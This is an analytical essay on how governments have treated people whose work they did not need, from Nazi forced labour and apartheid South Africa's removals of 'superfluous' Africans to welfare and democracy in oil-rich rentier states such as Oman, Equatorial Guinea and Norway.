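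One reason is that an employer who needs workers may not need any particular worker. If replacing a dead prisoner costs less than feeding a living one properly, a ruthless employer will let him die. Germany kept finding replacements by rounding up civilians, and by August 1944 about 7.6 million foreign civilians and prisoners were working there, most of them forced to.

French prisoners also worked for Germany, and very few of them died. Germany mostly observed the Geneva Convention in their case, and the Nazis ranked them above Soviet prisoners racially. Their labour can't have been worth enough more to explain the difference in death rates. Being needed for work probably saved hundreds of thousands of Soviet prisoners from starvation, but legal protection and a less hostile captor would have saved far more.

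### Did population economics drive the killing?

Götz Aly and Susanne Heim put forward the boldest version of the economic explanation in *Vordenker der Vernichtung* (1991), translated as *Architects of Annihilation*. They studied the young economists, agronomists and demographers who advised the German occupation authorities, especially in Poland. Many thought eastern Europe was poor because it had too many people, particularly peasants on tiny plots who ate nearly everything they grew and left nothing to invest.

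The reasoning followed a formula of the economist Paul Mombert:

$$N = V \times L$$

Here $N$ is what the economy can provide, $V$ is the number of people and $L$ is their standard of living. If output stays at 100 while the population drops from 100 to 80, each person's share rises from 1 to 1.25. Raising output would also increase each share, but that takes capital, which Germany wanted for the war. According to Aly and Heim, the experts therefore came to see removing people as a form of economic development. These schemes centred on Jews because many of them lived by small trade and crafts. Once they were removed, the authorities could merge or close their businesses and move Polish peasants into the remaining jobs.

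Aly and Heim show convincingly that respectable experts wrote this sort of thing and that officials read it. It is much less clear that these writings caused the murder of the Jews. Christopher Browning and Ulrich Herbert, among others, pointed out that Germany killed Jewish workers while its army and factories were asking to keep them.

In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic countries, asked Berlin whether he should have all Jews killed regardless of economic interests, such as the army's need for skilled men in arms plants. The ministry for the occupied East answered in December that economic considerations should in principle play no part. In September 1942 General Curt von Gienanth, the military commander in occupied Poland, reported that 300,000 of its roughly one million industrial workers were Jews, 100,000 of them skilled. He asked to keep them until Poles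 could replace them. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, replied that the Jewish workers would go to SS camps and that, as Hitler wished, they too would one day disappear. In November 1943 the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jews in the Lublin area in two days, many of them workers in camps that supplied the German war effort.

Browning adds that German administrators in the Warsaw and Łódź ghettos had already argued about the inhabitants' usefulness. Some wanted to let them starve and others wanted to put them to work. The second group had won by 1941, but the order to murder the Jews came anyway.

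Economic motives can explain a good deal about the order and timing of the deaths, but not the choice of victims. Christian Gerlach has argued that a food crisis in 1942 led officials to speed up the killing in Poland, and the murderers often began with people who had no job. The Łódź ghetto lasted until August 1944 largely because it produced goods for the army. Most of the people the experts counted as surplus in Poland were Polish peasants, yet Germany set out to kill every Jew, including those in Amsterdam and on Rhodes, whose murder did nothing for Polish farming.

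### Arendt and Rubenstein on superfluous people

Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who had fled Germany in 1933, made superfluousness a central idea of *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She argued that stateless refugees between the wars could be superfluous even if they had skills and had committed no crime, because they belonged to no political community that would guarantee their rights. Superfluousness in this sense was not mainly economic. In her view, the concentration camps went further by stripping prisoners of legal standing, then of the ability to make moral choices, and finally of individuality, until they were interchangeable. She stressed that the camps made little economic sense.

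Arendt connects the two meanings near the end of the book, where she warns that totalitarian methods will continue to tempt people in a world with growing populations and many economically useless people. Her distinction fits the German record better than a purely economic account does. Jewish metalworkers, for example, were valuable to the army, but no state would protect them.

Richard Rubenstein, an American theologian, generalised the economic argument in *The Age of Triage* (1983). He defined a surplus population as people who can find no viable role in their society, however few they are. He argued that modernisation keeps producing such people and that governments get rid of them by emigration, neglect or murder. His cases include the English enclosures (which pushed villagers off common land), the Irish Famine, the Armenian genocide, the Holocaust and Cambodia. Officials in apartheid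 South Africa also called some of the people they removed "surplus".

Ireland supports Rubenstein's argument fairly well. About a million people died, and landlords evicted tenants whose plots were more profitable as pasture. The Armenian and Jewish cases support it less, since many of the victims ran successful businesses. Rubenstein answers that a rising middle class among the majority wanted to take their place. But a merchant whose shop others want is hardly useless, and a definition that covers both him and a starving labourer could fit almost any victim.

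He also chose cases that ended badly. Germany had about six million registered unemployed in early 1932, and about a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933. Neither government killed people for being unemployed, and the United States created old-age pensions and unemployment insurance in 1935.

The German killing of psychiatric patients is better evidence for Rubenstein than most of his own examples. Between January 1940 and August 1941, doctors and officials gassed about 70,000 patients, most of them German. They selected victims using forms that recorded what work each patient could do, and patients who worked well had a better chance of being spared. But the victims had relatives, and bishops protested publicly. Hitler stopped the gassings in August 1941, though staff went on killing patients with drugs and hunger. People who care about a person without economic value can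 therefore give them some protection, but that protection may fail.

The history supports a narrower claim than Rubenstein's. Being classed as surplus puts people in much greater danger when a government already regards them as enemies or inferiors, wants something they have or consume, and faces no court or electorate that could stop it. In none of the cases here did uselessness lead to mass murder without these conditions.

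### When needed workers lose their freedom

Being needed can also be dangerous, because people who want labour may take it by force. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together.

Suppose a peasant family can grow 100 sacks of grain on land that anyone may settle, and needs 40 to live. A landowner would have to pay the family at least 100 sacks to hire it, so he would make nothing. If the government forbids the family to leave, he can take up to 60 sacks, minus the cost of guarding the family. In a crowded country with no free land, competition for work may push the family's income down towards 40 without force, so the landowner has little reason to pay for guards. Domar's main example was Russia, where the state tied peasants to the land in the sixteenth and seventeenth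 centuries as conquest opened new territory and peasants moved away.

Domar knew that western Europe was a problem for the theory. The Black Death of the fourteenth century made labour very scarce there, but serfdom declined. He concluded that scarce labour gives landowners a motive for serfdom, but whether they can impose it depends on politics.

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explain both outcomes in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). In their model an employer can spend money on force, which makes refusing the job worse for the worker. The worker accepts if

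$$U \geq \bar{u} - g$$

where $U$ is what the job is worth to the worker, $\bar{u}$ what they could get elsewhere and $g$ the harm that the employer's force does to that alternative. Scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, so forcing them to work harder pays better. But it also raises $\bar{u}$, since other employers want them too, and coercion pays less when workers have good alternatives. Scarcity tends to free workers who can get away, for example to a town that will take them in, and to bind workers who can't.

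Soviet prisoners were an extreme case of the second kind. Germany's labour shortage made their work more valuable, but they could not offer it to anyone else, so they got slightly more food and much more forced labour. Economically obsolete people would also have no other employer, so they would need something other than a job to fall back on, such as land, savings or a legal claim to support.

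## South Africa before and after the vote

In apartheid South Africa, employers badly needed some Africans as workers, while officials classed many others as superfluous. By 1960 neither group had any say in electing parliament. Since 1994 every adult citizen has had the vote, but a third of the workforce now has no job. The country therefore shows how much being needed helped people who couldn't vote, and how much the vote has helped people whom employers don't need.

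### Passes and homelands

In 1967 about 68% of South Africa's population was African and 19% white, according to official estimates in Horrell's *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa* (1968). The National Party had governed since 1948 on the principle that Africans were in "white" areas, including all the cities, only to work.

It enforced this through influx control, the laws that decided which Africans could live in towns. Africans over sixteen had to carry a reference book, or pass, and those without permission could stay in a town for only 72 hours. Cultural Survival, an advocacy group writing while the laws were still in force, counted 12 million pass-law arrests since 1948. The controls also stopped farm workers and miners from leaving for factory jobs, which generally paid better. Domar's landowners tied peasants to the land for the same reason.

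Section 10 of the urban areas law, as amended in 1952, gave some Africans a right to stay in a town. They included people who had lived there since birth and people who had worked there for one employer for ten years. Posel (1990), in *The State and Policy-Making in Apartheid's Second Phase*, explains that they kept this right even if they lost their jobs. Other Africans had to leave once they stopped serving "white needs".

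The government said Africans belonged in the homelands, ten scattered territories that it had made out of old African reserves and assigned to ethnic groups. From 1970 it made every African a citizen of one, including people who had never been there. According to *Apartheid and the Bantustans* (Evans, 2025), farming in the homelands had long since collapsed under land shortage and overcrowding, and most households depended on wages that migrants sent back from the mines and cities. An official commission had asked for £104 million over ten years to develop the homelands, but Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister responsible and later prime minister, refused to spend that much.

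Until about 1960 the government let urban employers decide how many African workers they needed. Then police killed 69 protesters at Sharpeville, and officials in the Bantu Affairs Department ("Bantu" was the official word for Africans) concluded that a large African workforce in the cities was a political danger. A 1967 law made factory owners in the main industrial areas ask permission to take on more Africans. In 1970 the government set a limit around Johannesburg of 2.5 African workers for each white one, and later lowered it to two. Posel points out that the officials were trying to reduce the number of African workers during an industrial boom, when employers wanted more of them.

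### The circular of 1967

In 1967 the department sent local officials General Circular No. 25, on moving "non-productive" Africans to the homelands. The circular described Africans as temporary residents of white areas who could stay for as long as they offered their labour there. People who became unfit for work or "superfluous in the labour market" would have to go to a homeland, even if they had been born somewhere else. The list covered:

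- old and disabled people, widows, women with dependent children, and families who did not qualify for family housing in town
- Africans on white farms who were too old or disabled to work, or whom farmers could no longer keep as tenants under the land laws, and people living on mission land or in "black spots" (African-owned land surrounded by white farms)
- doctors, lawyers, traders and industrialists, unless other Africans in the white areas needed their services

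The circular told officials to leave no stone unturned in getting these people resettled.

The third group shows that "superfluous" had little to do with economic obsolescence. A trader or industrialist with a profitable business could still have to leave, because the circular exempted only those whose services other Africans in the white areas needed. The first group includes mothers, whose work was essential to their families but brought employers no direct profit. In 1969 a deputy minister, G. F. van L. Froneman, called workers' wives and children "superfluous appendages".

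One explanation is that removing families made workers cheaper. The sociologist Harold Wolpe argued in 1972 that the reserves allowed employers to pay African men less than a family needed. Suppose a family needs 100 rand a month. An employer would have to pay about that much if the family lived in town on one wage, but could pay 70 if the wife grew food worth 30 rand in a reserve. By the late 1960s few families could grow nearly that much, but keeping them out of town still saved white taxpayers money on houses and schools. Overcoming Apartheid's *Forced Removals* adds that the government eventually wanted "independent" homelands to take responsibility for the welfare of everyone it had sent there.

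In Wright's terms, employers exploited the husband while the state excluded his wife and children. His usefulness to employers did not win his family the right to live with him, but his wages helped feed them. Households in the homelands that received money from a migrant worker fared better than those that didn't.

### What the removals included

The usual figure for the removals is 3.5 million people between 1960 and 1983. It comes from the Surplus People Project, a group of researchers and activists who published five volumes on the removals in 1983. The figure leaves out the many people whom officials moved within the homelands under "betterment" schemes, which regrouped scattered households into villages. *Contextualising Apartheid at the End of Empire* (Evans, 2019) gives a similar total for 1960 to 1980.

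The total is much too broad to use as a count of people whom the government considered economically useless. It includes more than 860,000 people who had to move under the Group Areas Act, which divided towns into racial zones. Many of these were Indian or Coloured, the official term for people of mixed ancestry. When the government demolished District Six in Cape Town, most of the adults kept working in the city but had further to travel. The government removed roughly 600,000 others to clear "black spots" or tidy the borders of the homelands. Many of them owned productive land, and neighbouring white farmers wanted them gone. The government also demolished whole townships and rebuilt them just inside a homeland, from which the residents commuted to the same jobs. These removals served racial and territorial aims, and would have made little sense as labour policy.

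The largest group, about 1.1 million people, was removed from white farms, and economic uselessness played a bigger part in these removals. Overcoming Apartheid attributes most of them to tractors and other machines that replaced farm workers. Evans puts more weight on a government campaign against African tenants, whose independence white farmers resented. Both causes probably contributed, since a farmer with a tractor had less reason to put up with tenants in exchange for their labour.

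Machines have pushed people off farms in many countries, but most of them could look for work in a town, just as the handloom weavers' children could go to work in the mills. South African law stopped people displaced from farms there from doing this, even though factories were hiring. As a result, many of them were superfluous only in the place where the law made them stay.

### Life in the resettlement areas

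Evans quotes an estimate that the population of the homelands rose from 4.7 million in 1960 to 11.3 million in 1980. Qwaqwa, a tiny homeland in the mountains next to Lesotho, grew from 24,000 people in 1970 to about 400,000 in 1982, mostly because of evictions from white farms.

The first families to arrive in a resettlement area usually found one-room huts and no clinic, running water or sanitation. There was hardly any work nearby, and many people lived on meagre government rations and food from soup kitchens. Malnutrition and dirty water killed many infants. Women suffered most, because they had to look after children and old people and could not legally go to the cities to find work.

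The government wanted these people out of the way at little cost, and it accepted that some would die as a result. It did not set out to kill them, as the German planners had intended in the Soviet Union. Cosmas Desmond, a Catholic priest, described the settlements in *The Discarded People* (1971). *Last Grave at Dimbaza* (1974), a film shown around the world, included footage of infants dying in one of them. The government was sensitive to embarrassment, and it responded by building more houses and bringing factories to Dimbaza. The wages were very low, but the factories gave some women an income of their own for the first time. People without jobs or votes got a little help because of foreign opinion, though mostly in places that journalists had heard of.

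Evans also found that as schools and services gradually improved, some younger people chose to leave white farms for the resettlement townships, where they could get an education and a house away from their elders.

### What needed workers could win

Employers' need for labour protected some Africans even before they had effective unions. Three times in the 1960s the Bantu Affairs Department drafted a law to abolish or override section 10 rights, and each time it dropped the clause. Posel credits much of this to business. Factories increasingly used semi-skilled workers, whom employers did not want to lose because they cost money to train. In 1968 an official told the Transvaal Chamber of Industries that if it supported abolishing the rights, employers could probably move African workers freely between the towns around Johannesburg, which they had long wanted, but the clause still failed.

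This protection also covered unemployed townspeople, because section 10 based their rights on birth, residence and past work. Employers were defending a reserve of labour they might want later, so their efforts also benefited people they didn't need at the time.

Their support had limits. In May 1967 a member of parliament defended sending foreign Africans out of the Western Cape. According to Hansard's *House of Assembly* (1967), he said exceptions should serve the African concerned, for example someone old or infirm, and not the "convenience of the employer", so in this case being useful was not a reason to let someone stay.

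Workers got much more by withholding their labour. On 9 January 1973 about 2,000 men at the Coronation brick works in Durban walked out, demanding 20 rand a week when the minimum was about nine. The strike was illegal, and the men refused to name leaders whom the police could arrest. They went back to work for roughly 11.50 rand a week. Strikes spread to textile mills, the docks and the city's own workers, and by the end of March at least 60,000 people had taken part. Most won smaller rises than they had asked for. The prime minister, John Vorster, told employers to see their workers as "human beings with souls". Police made arrests but mostly avoided violence, whereas at Sharpeville thirteen years earlier they had shot people who were protesting against passes.

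Unions that the law did not recognise grew out of these strikes. After the Soweto uprising of 1976, the government appointed a commission under the law professor Nic Wiehahn. In 1979 the commission proposed letting African workers join registered unions, partly because it thought unions would be easier to supervise inside the system than outside it. Parliament agreed that year but at first excluded migrant workers. The minister soon let them in, and by 1981 the main racial restrictions had been removed from the law. The government had hoped to tame the unions, but they used their new rights to organise faster. In 1985 many of them formed the Congress of South African Trade Unions (COSATU), which had about half a million members.

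The mineworkers' strike of 1987 shows the limits of this leverage. Some 300,000 miners stopped work for three weeks. The companies dismissed about 50,000 of them, and the strike ended without the pay rise the miners had demanded. Mine owners could not do without miners, but the homelands were full of superfluous people who wanted the jobs. This weakened the miners' bargaining position because the owners could replace many of the strikers.

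Elisabeth Jean Wood argues in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000) that strikes and protests helped end apartheid by making it unprofitable. As business leaders lost confidence, they invested less and came to prefer a settlement. In September 1985 the chairman of Anglo American, the country's largest company, led a group to Zambia to meet the African National Congress (ANC), the banned liberation movement. Parliament abolished the pass laws the next year. In 1988 perhaps two million workers stayed at home for three days to protest a law restricting strikes, and the government later gave way on the law's main points.

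Other pressures were strong too. Foreign banks stopped renewing loans in 1985, and the collapse of communism in eastern Europe made the ANC less frightening to whites. School pupils and unemployed young people led much of the revolt in the townships, where residents also refused to pay rent and boycotted white shops. Evans writes that rising unemployment and the spread of schooling in the homelands turned many young people there against the system. People without jobs could therefore make the country harder to govern. But strikes hit production directly, and it is hard to see what would have replaced them if employers had not needed African labour.

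### The vote with a third of the workforce unemployed

The first election with universal suffrage, in April 1994, brought the ANC to power under Nelson Mandela. Unemployment was then roughly 20%. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 33.7%, with 8.6 million unemployed and 16.8 million employed, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026). This rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. IT-Online's *Small increase in unemployment for Q3* (2026) reports a rate of 44% if one adds those who want a job but have given up looking or can't start one. On the narrower measure, 47.3% of people under 35 in the labour force were unemployed.

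Few of them are between jobs in the ordinary sense. Creamer Media's *Unemployment rate improves to 31.4%* (2026) reports that the share of unemployed people who had been out of work long term rose from 66.9% at the end of 2015 to 79.7% ten years later. (The statistics office changed its survey methods in 2025, so comparisons over time are only approximate.)

Nicoli Nattrass and Jeremy Seekings give reasons to doubt that unemployed South Africans are obsolete. In *Class, Race, and Inequality in South Africa* (2005), they argue that late apartheid left a divide between people with and without jobs, and that democracy has done too little to close it. Unions and large employers agree on minimum wages for an industry, and the government can extend the agreement to small firms that did not take part. Workers with jobs gain, but a clothing factory in a poor town may close or never open. Unemployed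 people with no employed relatives are worst off, because employers often hire by word of mouth.

On this account, some unemployed people could earn a living in low-wage industry if firms were free to hire them. Union supporters reply that very low wages would mainly create more working poor. Bad schools, slow growth, power cuts and the long distances between townships and workplaces also keep people out of work. All of these can change, at least in principle, so South Africa's unemployment is better evidence about how a democracy treats unemployed people than about people nobody could ever employ.

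### How the grants grew

South Africa began paying old-age pensions to white and Coloured people in 1928 and extended them to Africans in 1944, at a much lower rate. Governments narrowed the gap from the 1970s and closed it in 1993, a year before Africans could vote. The approaching election may explain the last step, but the earlier increases came from a government that Africans could not vote out.

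The largest expansion of grants came after the vote. In 1998 the government introduced a child support grant of 100 rand a month for poor children under seven, and by 2012 it had raised the age limit to eighteen. The number of people covered by grants rose from fewer than three million in the mid-1990s to about 19 million in early 2025, roughly 13 million of them children. About eight million more adults received the Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government created in 2020 for people without an income during the pandemic and then kept extending. Together the grants cost between 3% and 4% of national output.

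They seem to have reduced hunger. In official surveys, the share of households reporting it fell by about half between 2002 and 2019, though rising employment up to 2008 must also have helped. More than a quarter of young children are still stunted.

The anthropologist James Ferguson's *Give a Man a Fish* (2015) centres on these payments. He notes that mining companies once sent recruiters across southern Africa to find men, but many of those men's grandchildren are not wanted by any employer. The old promise that development would eventually bring everyone a job is therefore hard to believe. Ferguson thinks cash grants could become something better than charity, and suggests that citizens might claim them as a "rightful share" of the country's wealth, much as shareholders receive dividends without working for them.

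Ferguson's idea describes what the grants might become better than how they work now. For most of the democratic period, the government paid them to children, old people and people with disabilities. It offered nothing comparable to healthy adults who had never found a job. Unemployment insurance helped only those who had paid into it while working, and only for a limited time. In 2002 an official committee recommended a basic income of 100 rand a month for everybody. COSATU supported the proposal, but the cabinet rejected it, and ministers warned of dependency.

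The distress grant reached many of these adults eighteen years later. In 2024 it was worth 370 rand a month. This was below subsistence level, since it was less than half of the 796 rand that the statistics office calculated a person needed for food alone.

### What the vote did and did not secure

The vote, or the constitution that came with it, gave people without work some things that apartheid had denied them. They can live in any town and look for a job there, and officials can't send them away for being unproductive. Old and disabled people of every race now receive the same pension. Social grants reach nearly half the population, so a party that proposed to abolish them would probably lose badly.

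Some of this protection comes from legal rights rather than the vote. In 2004 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government had to pay grants to permanent residents who were not citizens, in a case brought by poor immigrants from Mozambique. The immigrants could not vote, but the constitution promised social security to "everyone". Such rights can sometimes protect people who have neither useful work nor political power, though this depends on the government obeying the courts.

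A government that depends on votes can still neglect people badly. In 2015 and 2016 the health department of Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, ended its contract with the Life Esidimeni psychiatric hospitals, partly to save money. Patients' families warned officials beforehand, but the officials went ahead. The department moved more than 1,400 patients out, many of them to unlicensed charities with too little food and too few trained staff, and 144 died. The families exposed what had happened and won compensation. Few of the patients could have made much use of a vote, and others had to fight for them.

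The vote has also failed to get most unemployed people a job or an income they can live on. They are numerous enough to swing an election, but they don't vote as a bloc because they differ in language, region and party loyalty, and many young people don't vote at all. The ANC kept its majority for thirty years while unemployment rose, losing it only in 2024. Unemployed people had little to bargain with between elections, whereas the COSATU unions were formally allied with the ANC and could shut down a factory.

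Some improvements after 1994 had causes other than the vote. The new rulers did not share the old government's view that Africans were foreigners in most of the country, and many had relatives who had lived through the removals. White voters had repeatedly backed the National Party while it carried out the removals. The vote helped Africans because they were a large majority, and a smaller group of superfluous people might gain much less from it.

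The grants also depend on an economy that still employs 16.8 million people. Personal income tax provides more than a third of tax revenue, and workers pay much of the sales tax. Many workers have unemployed parents, children or cousins whom they would otherwise have to support, so they have a selfish reason to accept the cost of the grants.

Giving each of the country's roughly 63 million people enough money for food would cost about 600 billion rand a year at 2024 prices, or 8% of national output. That is about twice what the grants cost now, and it would not cover rent, clothes or school. If most workers became obsolete, the government would have to raise most of the money from the owners of machines and land, who might have no unemployed relatives and could move some of their wealth abroad.

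## Oil states that do not depend on their people's work

South Africa's government pays for its grants largely by taxing people who work, whereas the government of a rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and collects little tax from its people. Kuwait, for example, has no personal income tax, and a small workforce, much of it foreign, produces the oil that pays for most government spending. Its rulers could go on collecting this money if most citizens stopped working. Rentier states are therefore the best available test of how rulers treat people whose work and taxes they do not need.

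### Two opposite predictions

The economist Hossein Mahdavy wrote about Iran as a rentier state in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory in a 1987 book. By then the governments of oil-producing countries had become much richer. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies had controlled most of the world's oil trade and kept much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' local assets or forced them to accept less favorable terms. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) cites an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

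Rentier state theorists expected rulers to use oil money to buy consent. Rulers would provide schools, hospitals, cheap petrol and government jobs while collecting almost no tax, and in return people would leave politics to them.

Economists who built formal models of selfish rulers in oil states predicted that these rulers would keep the oil money and let their people go poor. On this view, a ruler has two reasons to spend on the population, which are to raise output and to reduce the danger of revolt. Oil removes most of the first reason, and schools may even increase the danger of revolt, because people who can read and organise are harder to rule.

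### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Each prediction has come true somewhere. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) begins with Oman under Sultan Qaboos and Equatorial Guinea under Teodoro Obiang. The two countries had similar resource income per head, and each man ruled as an autocrat for decades.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per head, 1995–2014 | a little over $8,000 | a little over $8,000 |
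| Measure of early deaths | child mortality | infant mortality |
| Deaths per 1,000 live births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Deaths per 1,000 live births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

Child mortality normally means deaths before age five, and infant mortality means deaths before age one, so the two series may not measure the same thing. If they don't, the gap is wider than it looks, because deaths before five include deaths before one. The rate fell by 94% in Oman and by 59% in Equatorial Guinea.

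Another weakness of the comparison is that Oman began exporting oil in 1967, while Equatorial Guinea became a large producer only in the mid-1990s, after a decade of terror under Obiang's uncle had wrecked the country. Part of the gap therefore reflects the years before Obiang had much oil money to share. But he had plenty by 2010, and his country was still doing worse than the sub-Saharan African average.

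Oman's own history is better evidence, because policy there changed abruptly. Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, hated debt and stalled the few schools and clinics he had started. Like the rulers in the formal models, he thought education bred rebellion, and he told British diplomats that they had lost India because they "educated the people". In 1968 he gave 75% of his budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education.

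Rebels had been fighting Said in the southern region of Dhofar since 1965. Their main grievance was that Oman stayed poor while its oil income grew and its neighbours prospered. In 1968 they became openly Marxist and set out to take over the whole country. A second group emerged in 1969 and began organising discontented young people across Oman. After that group attacked the army in 1970, Qaboos and his British backers deposed Said.

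The new sultan, Qaboos, started work on schools, clinics and water supplies within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from three in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Total government spending more than doubled by 1971, but oil income was growing so fast that this came to only 92% of revenue. Qaboos also kept spending heavily on the army, which took 45% of a much larger budget in 1975, and by 1976 he had defeated the rebels. He could afford both soldiers and clinics, while a poorer ruler might have had to choose between them.

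Eibl and Hertog conclude that oil rulers provide welfare when an organised mass movement threatens to replace them. A plot among generals does not have this effect, because the ruler can buy off the generals directly. The best-known plot against Obiang fits this pattern, since better public healthcare would have done little to stop it. In 2004 Zimbabwe arrested a planeload of mercenaries who were on their way to overthrow him.

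Saudi Arabia's response to the Arab uprisings of 2011 also fits this pattern. King Abdullah promised about $130 billion for housing, wages and benefits, along with 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police.

However, a rebellion does not always make a ruler provide for his people. Said faced one for five years and gave his people almost nothing. His son responded differently to the same rebels, but he came to power only through a coup, with the help of a foreign power that wanted a stable Oman.

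### Testing the threat explanation

Eibl and Hertog compared countries around the world since 1950 to see whether Oman was typical. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently earned at least $500 per person from oil, and as threatened if experts rated mass movements against the regime as a substantial danger. They compared each threatened country with a combination of unthreatened countries where health or schooling had previously followed a similar path.

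In oil-rich countries where a movement sought to take over the central government, access to health care and education became more equal over the next 15 years. Secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison. The study found no consistent improvement in oil-poor countries, where rulers had less money to spend on both security and welfare. It also found no consistent improvement where the rebels wanted to break away, presumably because better schools do little for people who want their own state.

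The result held for left-wing movements but not for the few religious or fascist ones. Repression also increased after threats of every kind, so people in the oil states got both better schools and harsher policing. Eibl and Hertog did not test whether oil rulers who face no threat provide less than rulers without oil, which is the prediction that matters most for people with no leverage.

Other research on that question is mixed. Most studies find that oil is associated with worse health and schooling, but many of them compare countries with the same income per head, which can mislead. Suppose a country earning $2,000 a head discovers oil worth another $8,000 a head. Its ruler steals most of the money but builds some clinics, and child mortality falls to the level usual for a country on $4,000. The country looks badly neglected next to others on $10,000, but its people are healthier than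 they would have been without the oil.

Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, avoids much of this problem by following countries before and after major resource discoveries. He finds that income and education rose and infant mortality fell, though democratic institutions weakened. Bellinger and Fails (2021), in *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?*, find that oil is particularly likely to harm children's survival under autocrats with short time horizons. Such rulers spend the money on the supporters who keep them in office. This fits with the Omani story, since a ruler who fears a coup next month will pay his officers, while one who faces a long rebellion has time to benefit from building schools.

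Rulers who don't need their people's work have often let some of the oil money reach the population, and misery like Equatorial Guinea's is not the rule. But the amount depends heavily on who can endanger the ruler. The rebels in Dhofar could endanger Oman's ruler because they had rifles, mountains to hide in and support from abroad.

### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

People who receive generous benefits but have no say in government can lose those benefits if the ruler changes his mind, so it matters whether oil also prevents democracy.

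In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and religion. He suggested three reasons. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spending high, which reduces people's demand for a say in how they spend it. They can also pay for strong security forces. Finally, oil can make a country rich without moving its people into the skilled factory and office jobs that gave workers elsewhere the means to organise.

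Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such comparisons may reflect other lasting differences between countries. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been a monarchy even without oil. They used data going back to 1800 to follow each country over time. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, democracy was lower when resource income was higher in only eight. It was higher in 19, and there was no clear pattern in 26. Their statistical models, which allowed for fixed differences between countries, also found no evidence that resource income reduced democracy.

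Andersen and Ross used the same data to argue that this result came from mixing two periods. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per head before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Even then, foreign companies took much of the money, so for most of those two centuries governments had no oil wealth to resist democracy with. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as producers, and five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil income per head are counted as producers.

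They also criticised the country-by-country comparisons for lacking a control group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries changed much more, so oil may still have held the oil states back.

This is a good answer to the claim that oil has no effect, but the estimated effect is modest and depends on the year chosen for the break. With a break in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years. With a break in 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think the takeover of foreign oil companies explains the change, but admit that they can't prove it without better data on when each takeover happened.

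According to Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, investors avoid badly governed countries, and rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries. This should make a link between oil and dictatorship harder to detect, so the link is unlikely to arise simply because dictatorships produce more oil. Ross also cites *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013), which combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a robust and nontrivial negative effect on democracy. He adds that no country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico has successfully become democratic since 1960.

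If oil money protects autocrats, losing it should weaken them. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), Andersen, Hamang and Ross studied 36 countries whose oil production per head had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, democracy scores had risen by about nine percentage points relative to the trend among the oil producers, and by about 13 points in countries whose production peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy grew and elections became more competitive.

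The timing fits the idea that rulers give people more say when the state loses income that doesn't come from the public. But other events around the same time could explain the change in some of these countries, and they were still much less democratic than countries without oil. Shrinking budgets may have mattered as much as any new need for taxpayers, because a ruler who runs short of money has less to spend on police and favours.

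### Norway and the order of events

Norway found a huge oil field in 1969 and became one of the richest countries in the world without losing its democracy. It already had competitive elections, independent courts and a capable civil service. Terry Lynn Karl, in *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997), argued that these institutions helped it correct its mistakes and resist spending the money too fast. Norway was also prosperous enough that it did not urgently need new revenue.

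Norway's government taxes oil profits heavily, owns a large part of the industry and saves most of the proceeds in a fund that invests abroad. Under a rule from 2001, it may on average spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, now estimated at 3% a year. A later parliament could drop the rule, so it works only as long as voters and politicians support it.

One country can't show that institutions made the difference, but other evidence supports this. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that had an oil shock with combinations of similar countries that did not. Democracy suffered in the long run in most cases, but not in countries that were already highly democratic before the shock.

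A 1997 Brazilian law divides royalties from offshore oil among municipalities by a formula based on their location, their population and the oil price. Mayors control none of these, so the money is distributed almost at random, much as in an experiment. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, studied about 950 municipalities and found that the windfalls helped incumbents win re-election where local institutions were weak. Incumbents there hired more public employees and spent more on administration and on their campaigns.

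These results are encouraging for countries that already have strong courts and honest elections. But Norway is only a partial test, because it has always needed its people's work. Most adults have jobs, and Norwegians pay high taxes on their wages and purchases. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large income from something other than work. We still don't know whether its institutions would survive if nearly all income came from such a source and most voters had no work to withhold.

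### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

The Arab monarchies of the Gulf come closer to not depending on their people's work because they have so much oil and gas for so few citizens. Saudi Arabia pumps roughly a hundred barrels of oil a year for each inhabitant, while Nigeria pumps two or three. Even if Nigeria's government shared its oil income equally, most Nigerians would still be poor.

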